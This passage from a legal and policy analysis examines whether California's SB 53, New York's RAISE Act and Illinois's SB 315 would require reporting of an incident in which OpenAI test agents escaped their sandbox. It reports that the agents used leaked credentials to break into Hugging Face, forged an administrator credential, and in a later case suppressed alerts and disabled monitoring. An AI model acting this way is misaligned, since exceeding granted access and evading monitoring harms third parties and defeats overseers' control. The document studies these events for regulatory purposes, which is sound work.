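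Some OpenAI staff knew by the end of June that agents under test were misusing the company's own systems. OpenAI wrote that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant. This matters for any law whose deadline starts when a firm "discovers" an incident. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a manager has to make the discovery or whether an engineer's knowledge is enough.

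### Who knew what between 10 and 21 July

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials already exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in the company's systems, to get further in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 processing units in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

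Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but said it didn't know which model powered the system. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

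On 19 July another alert went off inside OpenAI's research network, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

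OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The state of California alleges that OpenAI has claimed it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The technical report partly supports both versions. An internal alert started the investigation, but it came six days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to confirm what had happened.

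### What OpenAI told the public, and when

The July disclosure left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

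Two lawyers at LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026), gave the most useful list of missing facts in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They asked, among other things, what pressures the test had put on the models, how long OpenAI had taken to notice the breach, and whether OpenAI should have seen the risk from earlier incidents. OpenAI answered many such questions over the next few weeks.

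| Question | OpenAI's answer on 21 July | Its answer by the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | The second model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Had anything similar happened before? | None given | Yes, from May onwards, and staff had investigated two alerts |
| How long did detection take? | No dates given | The intrusion ended on 13 July and the alert came on 19 July |
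| Why did the models do it? | They were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | Some tasks were impossible, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents led them astray |
| Whom else did it affect? | Only Hugging Face named | The agents had also used accounts on four other services |

OpenAI had no obvious legal duty to publish any of this, and it deserves credit for including the alerts that its staff had mishandled. It conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. But the public learned about those signals a month after the first announcement, and OpenAI chose what to disclose and when.

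### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, so whether the breach qualifies under one law largely settles the question for the others. The definition has four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
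2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a manner that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

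The first three categories require actual harm, and the breach meets none of them. No injury has come to light, which rules out the first and third. The second is a closer fit because catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But the law also sets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and Arnold and Llerena described the financial harm to Hugging Face as limited.

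Under the third category, a developer would have to report a model that escaped and caused one minor injury, but not one that escaped and took over part of another company's servers. Most security experts would probably learn more from the second event. Arnold and Llerena objected that if developers report only deaths and enormous losses, governments will receive reports about events they would have heard of anyway.

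### The fourth category

Only the fourth category could cover the breach, and it requires several things to be true at once.

Deception is hard to define for a computer program. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every means they had to solve the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August report somewhat strengthens the case for deception, because some agents forged an administrator's credential and others planted a file under the name of one that OpenAI's systems trusted.

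Both tricks fooled software, but the law requires deception "against the frontier developer". A court might decide that fooling a company's security system counts as deceiving the company, just as using a forged card at a cash machine defrauds the bank. Or it might decide that the agents bypassed the company's security without deceiving the company.

It is easier to show that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, because they repeatedly got past network restrictions meant to keep them offline.

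The breach began during an evaluation, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in the software it is given. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it wasn't designed to test whether models would trick OpenAI or attack a real company, so they thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply to the breach. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that removing a model's safeguards and telling it to hack invites it to get around controls. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, which described its models' actions as unintended. It also wouldn't cover the events of May, when agents tried to get around the same controls during training runs that had nothing to do with hacking.

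Arnold and Llerena expected the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible damage to some extent, and a breach with limited losses is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the incident showed OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in August that the agents' abilities represented "a critical shift in the security landscape", and that autonomous agents could now successfully attack well-defended live systems. That statement would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the breach revealed no material increase in risk. Even so, the law doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, and it requires the manner of the deception to show the increase, which is narrower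 than showing that the model is dangerous.

Given the facts available by the end of August, the case for a duty to report looks stronger than it did in July. It is still far from certain, because California would have to prove every element of the fourth category against OpenAI.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was much firmer, reporting that developers have to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first claim leaves out the fourth category of incident, which requires no harm. The second treats an exclusion for tests of deceptive behaviour as if it covered safety testing in general. KQED may still have been right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the text of the law is less clear than the article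 suggests.

### Whether Cal OES received a report

Neither OpenAI nor Cal OES is known to have said whether the company filed a report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the remark didn't name Cal OES. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside the state's disclosure rules, which suggests that OpenAI may not have filed, though it could have done so as a precaution.

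Outsiders can't use a public-records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the breach, because SB 53 exempts incident reports. The anonymised totals due from January 2027 will answer the question only if the total for 2026 is zero, which would mean that OpenAI reported nothing.

Even a clear reporting duty might not have led to a warning in time. If the law had plainly covered the takeover of the package service in June, and OpenAI had discovered it on 27 June, when staff first investigated, the 15-day deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had discovered it only in the fuller investigation of 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

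### Deciding whether to report takes the facts in the report

Deciding whether the fourth category applies requires knowing what the agents did, whether they concealed it, what the test was for and how dangerous the models have become. An incident report is supposed to supply these facts. Arnold and Llerena argued that the state laws put the steps in the wrong order by making reporting depend on conclusions that only an investigation can reach.

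The problem resembles Kwon and Casper's circle, except that nobody doubts that SB 53 covers OpenAI. The company decides first whether an event qualifies, and it has the logs. But even with its records and outside help, OpenAI took until August to publish an account of what its agents had done. During the first 15 days, a developer may not know whether its model deceived it, and waiting to be sure may mean missing the deadline. If it decides that the event doesn't qualify, Cal OES has nothing to review and no reason to ask.

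The public learned about this breach because the agents attacked a company that noticed and disclosed it. Suppose instead that the example firm's coding model takes over one of the firm's own servers, forges a few credentials and goes no further. The engineers repair the server. A manager reads the fourth category, decides that the break-in wasn't deception and files no report. She may be right, but nobody outside the firm can review her decision. If the same model later escapes the firm's systems, Cal OES won't know that there was an earlier warning.

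The state would not have learned much from a report in any case, because SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. OpenAI's voluntary post of 21 July contained more than that but still omitted the alerts of June and early July.

### Proposals for a wider definition

Arnold and Llerena proposed that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggested including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. Developers should report loss of control or the theft of a model even if it does no harm. An agency would need the power to refine the list as it learned which events matter, and to investigate serious ones.

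OpenAI also called for a stronger law. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

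Two members of Congress introduced a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of AI evading human control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reportable events include ten or more deaths, $100 million of damage, a loss of control, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer could therefore argue that it need not report the breach that the bill's sponsors cited. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew about the attack, which probably explains the mismatch.

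The table applies each definition to three events at OpenAI. In the third, which OpenAI disclosed in October, agents already in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Attorney General Rob Bonta mentions this in his lawsuit, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

| Definition | Agents take over OpenAI's package service (June) | Agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Agents suppress alerts and disable monitoring (October) |
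|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth category in the three state laws | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but a closer fit |
| OpenAI's proposal | No, because it affected only OpenAI | Yes | No, unless it affected a third party |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because it happened in a test | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach but not the earlier internal failure, which might have helped prevent the breach if it had been reported. Regulators have a greater need to hear about these earlier failures, because once a model has broken into another company, the victim may well raise the alarm itself. The proposal was also mainly about monitoring, so a developer might have to watch for such conduct but not report it to the state. Monitoring would still help, because developers can't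 report incidents they haven't noticed.

The main objection to a wide definition is its cost. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a warning from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, that rules like those OpenAI wanted could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller rivals. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had argued against burdening small companies a year earlier, when it lobbied against SB 53. The objection applies more strongly to continuous monitoring than to incident reports, because writing down a date and a short description takes little work.

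A wide definition could also discourage developers from looking for problems, since a firm that tests its models more thoroughly will find more to report. Arnold and Llerena suggested letting firms combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a firm can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessments. Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response to an incident, they would accept a brief notice first and a fuller account later. They would reserve the heavier duties for a narrow group of serious events. This division seems sensible because an agency can't reconstruct an incident it never heard about, and it can discard short reports about trivial ones.

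### The state's investigation

California's Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of the month. Bonta said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, in testing or after release (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Federal Trade Commission was also looking into OpenAI and other developers.

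By then OpenAI had found more cases. On 30 September it said it had notified 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models, meaning behaviour that departed from what the company wanted. Some models had got past an organisation's security controls, and others might have made a website harder to reach. Duball mentions unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

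A subpoena avoids much of the difficulty with SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because the Attorney General can investigate possible violations of other laws without first proving that such an incident took place. But it doesn't guarantee useful answers. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Those messages allegedly described selected incidents only in general terms, and OpenAI allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

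The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI admitted to much more than it had announced in July. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the breach one of "80 known incidents".

The number comes from the state's account of what OpenAI said, and the company may not have used the words "lost control". An agent that opened one forbidden web page and a group of agents that took over a server might each count as one incident. The number also can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because a single incident can affect several organisations or none outside OpenAI. If the figure is roughly right, though, Hugging Face's disclosure led the state to dozens of events that no reporting rule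 had clearly brought to its attention.

### People v. OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested the models in secure conditions. According to the California Department of Justice, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape in the preceding weeks. The technical report supports the claim about missed signs, at least in outline. The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI knew enough at the time to make the attack foreseeable, as the state alleges.

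The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a law on public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal idea that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public, such as storing explosives in a town. Neither law depends on how many people died or whether a model deceived its developer.

SB 53 doesn't appear in the caption or in the complaint's introduction, and neither Boone nor Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported a claim under it. It could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies was in the framework OpenAI published for SB 53, failing to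 follow it would also violate SB 53. But in the introduction, the state uses the alleged failure as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, which it can argue without establishing what the framework required.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the conduct and repay people who lost money. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, Smalley reports. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation and held both named defendants responsible, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The court order may matter more than the money because it could impose conditions on internal testing that California law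 doesn't already set out.

The suit also gives the state another way to get information. Both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes about what a company may withhold. Officials might therefore learn more about OpenAI's internal incidents from this case than from several years of reports under SB 53. But the state could sue only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the breach public.

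### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. It announced its models' role the day after it linked them to the Hugging Face breach. The day before the announcement, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, KQED reported. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its findings, and worked with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an independent review of the models' behaviour. It presented its findings at Black Hat, a large security conference.

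OpenAI wrote that it had stopped all training and use of the prototype by 25 July and locked away its weights. It tightened the network restrictions in its research systems, and planned more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. It described the breach as an unusual combination of events, and noted that the models had been running without the safeguards it uses in its products, which it said would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This gives customers some reassurance, but gives less to regulators interested in internal use, because developers deliberately remove such safeguards from internal models.

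In September, OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The company called for mandatory national rules too. It has argued that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough" and that developers need shared standards on when to slow down or stop.

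OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

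OpenAI has a point about other developers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If other developers conclude from the lawsuit that OpenAI would have been better off publishing less, they may disclose less in their own technical reports. A clear duty on every developer to report such events would largely remove the disadvantage of disclosing them.

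But the allegations go beyond the technical problem that all developers share, to what OpenAI did about the warnings, what it told the public about its testing, and what it gave the state. OpenAI's record of openness only partly answers the allegation about what it gave the state, because a company can publish a long and candid report on one incident while withholding the details of dozens of others. The state alleges that OpenAI did roughly that.

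## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: what registration and other added duties reveal

SB 53 leaves California's officials to work out which firms it covers, and gives them no clear way to check what those firms report. New York and Illinois have copied most of the law and tried to fix parts of it. Both states will require large frontier developers to register from January 2027, and Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor from 2028.

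Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire original text. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, noted that the amendment brought the law closer to California's but left some differences. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

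Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin the yearly audits.

### What New York's disclosure statement contains

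The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The developer files it with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The statement must identify:

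- the developer, with every name it does business under
- its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York
- its owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a private company now or in the past five years, or at least 50% of a public one now
- three contacts to receive questions from officials

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owner. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. Registered developers also share the office's running costs.

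Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November 2026 and that the state had not named any company it considers covered.

### Who the law covers, but not what they run

The circle Kwon and Casper describe begins with a regulator who doesn't know which firms fall within her jurisdiction. Registration breaks it there for any firm that files. The office gets the firm's name and a contact, and learns that the firm has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. An official could not work that out from the size of the example firm's cluster. The duty applies during development, so the office should hear from the firm well before any release.

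The published list also makes a firm's silence easier to notice than under New York City's hiring law. Employees, rivals and reporters can see that a well-known developer is missing and ask why. They still can't tell whether it is breaking the law, because firms decide for themselves whether they have to register, and those with little revenue are exempt.

The statement describes the company, so the office would not learn from it how many frontier models a firm has, what they can do or which ones its staff use. If the example firm registers in January 2027 and trains three more models for internal use over the next two years, it seems to owe no update until January 2029, because its name, offices and owners stay the same. Selling a model triggers a renewal, even though the firm never had to list its models.

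The office can ask about them, but the Act makes the contacts responsible only for "receiving inquiries" and gives the office no express power to demand records or inspect systems.

The office may be able to close much of this gap through rules. The Act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and separately allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements. A rule could ask each developer to list the frontier models its staff use, when that use began, and how many people and automated agents have access. Developers might object that the legislature had already listed what the statement must identify, and that the list ends with the contacts. The office could reasonably reply that the rulemaking section would mean little if it could ask only for what the Act already requires.

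### Seventy-two hours instead of fifteen days

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it is equally unclear under all three laws whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified. But developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois, compared with 15 days in California.

The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline could have mattered in July, when the attack on Hugging Face began on the 11th. If the takeover of OpenAI's package service had counted as an incident, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 or 20 July, depending on when OpenAI discovered the takeover. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June or 8 July, before the attack.

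In Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a firm can't delay its report until its investigation ends. New York uses the same test but adds an alternative, the developer's own "determination" that an incident has occurred, and doesn't specify that the earlier date counts. A firm might argue that it can take a month to reach a determination and then report within three days. The office should reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

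Reports written in three days will sometimes be wrong, and writing them takes time from people who are trying to contain the problem. Both states reduce these problems by asking for little more than a date and a short description, and by letting the developer amend the report later. A rough early notice seems worthwhile if officials treat it as provisional.

Like California, both states may accept federal incident reporting in place of state reporting. Only New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. The Illinois exception is wider in one way, because a developer that follows approved federal rules may also count as complying with the rest of the Act. But Illinois can approve only federal rules that require comparable independent audits.

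### Summaries that New York can pass on

Both states also copied California's requirement for quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the weakness that a developer summarises only the assessments it has chosen to make. New York is slightly stricter about timing, because a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to tell Cal OES.

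New York's office may pass the summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. They stay exempt from public-records requests. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Only staff with a "specific need to know" may read those summaries, though this can include staff of the Attorney General, who alone can sue under the Act.

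Arnold and Llerena found such limits confusing. They wrote that important findings about internal models would be "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". A firm has done most of the work once it has produced the information, and the federal government will often be better placed than a state to act on a threat to national security. Each extra recipient adds a risk of leaks, which is a reason to share the information through a secure channel. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators, which would suit an office that is already part of a financial regulator.

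### Employees in New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. This weakens registration, because employees are the people most likely to tell the office about a model missing from the disclosure statement. They would have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers independent contractors, so it may protect some people whom California's special rules leave out. But unlike the California and Illinois laws, the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

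Illinois copied California's protection for employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect other employees who report violations of SB 315. The drafters seem to have made a mistake in the public-records exemption for employees' reports, which refers to Section 30 of the Act, although the protections are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but an engineer who fears losing her job might not want to rely on that.

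### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described this as a move from self-reported compliance to third-party verification and compared it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and the law doesn't require the state to approve auditors. New York City's hiring law illustrates the risk, since the State Comptroller's staff found problems with the quality and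 independence of its bias audits.

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. An auditor can therefore compare a summary with the assessment it is based on, which no official in California has a clear right to do. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor could ask for the internal records that the Midas Project never saw, and would have to report any material departure from the framework and the company's reasons for it.

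Incident reporting falls under Section 15, which the audit doesn't cover. The auditor may examine how the firm identifies and responds to incidents, because the firm's framework must describe that, but the law doesn't require her to check whether the firm reported every incident it should have.

The developer must give the auditor all the "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act doesn't mention access to the models themselves, the systems they run on or staff. An auditor could argue that logs and test results are necessary materials, but the wording less clearly gives her a right to run her own tests on an internal model. The developer may require her to read documents on its premises and restrict what she copies or writes down.

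Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Officials might therefore learn that the auditor found a serious departure from the framework but not which model was involved.

SB 315's record-keeping rule is also hard to apply to a firm that never releases a model. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years". But the law shares California's definition of "deploy", under which a purely internal model is never deployed, so it is unclear when the five years begin. A separate rule does require the firm to keep whatever it redacts for five years.

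### The three states compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | With the office in the Department of Financial Services; renewed every two years | With the emergency management agency; renewed every year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to Cal OES | Within 72 hours, to the office | Within 72 hours, to the agency and the Attorney General |
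| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to Cal OES | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to the agency |
| Who may see the summaries | Staff with a need to know | Authorised staff, and other government bodies if the office decides | Staff with a need to know |
| Outside checking | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028; the state gets a redacted report |
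| Maximum fine for breaking the firm's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

All three exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

### Whether the added duties are worth their cost

Levi and colleagues wrote that SB 315 adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* for a single federal law to replace the state laws, calling a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A developer covered by all three laws would have to report one incident to four offices. It would also send at least twelve summaries a year if it kept to the quarterly schedule.

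Most of that duplication adds little work for firms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three states use the same core template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York as identical. A firm can write one summary and send it to all three states. In practice, firms will follow the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in every state, so California may hear of them sooner than its own law requires. The work would increase if each state began to ask different questions. New York's rulemaking power is therefore both the best prospect for learning about internal models and the part of these laws most likely to make the states' requirements diverge.

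Registration is easy to justify because it takes only a few pages and lets officials know whom to ask. Illinois's audit is more expensive, but it is required only of firms with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million audit would cost such a firm less than 0.2% of its revenue. The time it takes from safety staff and the risk of letting an outsider read sensitive documents may matter more than the fee. The audit is the only independent check in the three laws, though a weak auditor could give officials false confidence.

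John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Arnold and Llerena also favour disclosure, but want it to focus more on models that the public can't use. They want investigative powers for governments, and auditors to check what firms report. The case for auditors is stronger for internal models, because outsiders can't test a firm's disclosures against the model itself, as they can with a released one.

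New York will need staff to use the information it collects. Its new office got its first full-time employee only in September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Charging developers for the office's costs should help it hire more people.

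### The example firm in New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. The example firm hasn't deployed its model, because no third party has it. But its New York team uses the model every day, and the natural reading is that a model operates where people use it. The firm could argue that the model runs on servers in California and only its answers reach New York. Even so, if the New York team's research helps improve the model, the firm is developing it partly in the state.

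So the firm should register by 1 January 2027. The office would learn the firm's owners, addresses and contacts, and could infer that it has a frontier model or is training one. The statement would not show that 300 engineers use the model or that an automated copy can edit training code. The first internal-use summary might include these facts, but the Act doesn't require it to.

If the firm doesn't register, the fine of $1,000 a day would come to $365,000 a year. The firm has annual revenue of $2 billion, so it takes in $1,000 about every 16 seconds. The Attorney General might also seek up to $1 million for the firm's failure to transmit a required document. The firm's managers could worry more about being asked why it is missing from the public list than about either sum.

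The higher fine for repeat violations is a modest improvement on California's. A ten-day delay would cost the firm $2 million, so California's $1 million fine could not deter it from breaking a safety promise to avoid the delay. With a $3 million fine for a second violation, complying would cost the firm less than the expected fine if the chance of detection were above 67%, which is still a high chance for a model that outsiders can't see.

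The firm has no staff in Illinois, so it doesn't have to file a disclosure statement there. The text puts no such geographic limit on the audit duty, which, read literally, would apply to every large frontier developer in the world. But courts usually presume that a state's law stops at its border, so the firm could reasonably decline the audit. The only law with an outside check would then not reach it in practice. If one of its engineers moved to Chicago and used the model from home, the firm would probably have to register in Illinois and would have a much weaker argument against the audit. It could avoid both problems by removing her access.

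If the audit did apply, its value would depend on the firm's records. For example, a firm's framework might promise that no model will change training code without human approval. SB 315 doesn't require the firm to keep logs of such changes, so an auditor who asked for them in late 2028 might find that the firm had kept only the past two weeks. The auditor could report that the firm's controls were poor, but could not establish whether the model had changed the code without approval during the other fifty weeks of the year.

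## US federal proposals and inquiries: power to demand information from firms one must first identify

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required AI developers to tell the US government about models they use only internally. A 2023 executive order created such a duty, but it lasted less than fifteen months. Since then, members of Congress have proposed replacements, the White House has negotiated a voluntary accord, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has begun demanding documents.

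### The 2023 duty to report training runs

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. A company had to report on the training and how it protected that work, on who held the model's weights and how they secured them, and on the results of its safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

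A company had to report on the same schedule whether or not it ever planned to release the model, so the example firm would have had to file its first report before training began.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. The example firm rents a cluster that sustains 4 × 10^19. Chips usually run at a third to a half of their theoretical maximum during training, so this cluster's maximum would be between 0.8 × 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^20, which may or may not have been above the threshold. If it was, the owner would have had to report the cluster, and officials could have asked who was renting it. That would have given the government a lead that didn't come from the developer.

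Under President Biden's executive order on AI, officials would have learned that a model existed and how well its developer guarded it, but little about how staff used it afterwards. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it. Donald Trump, whose party had campaigned against the order for hindering innovation, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

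### S.2938: the code and the weights, on request

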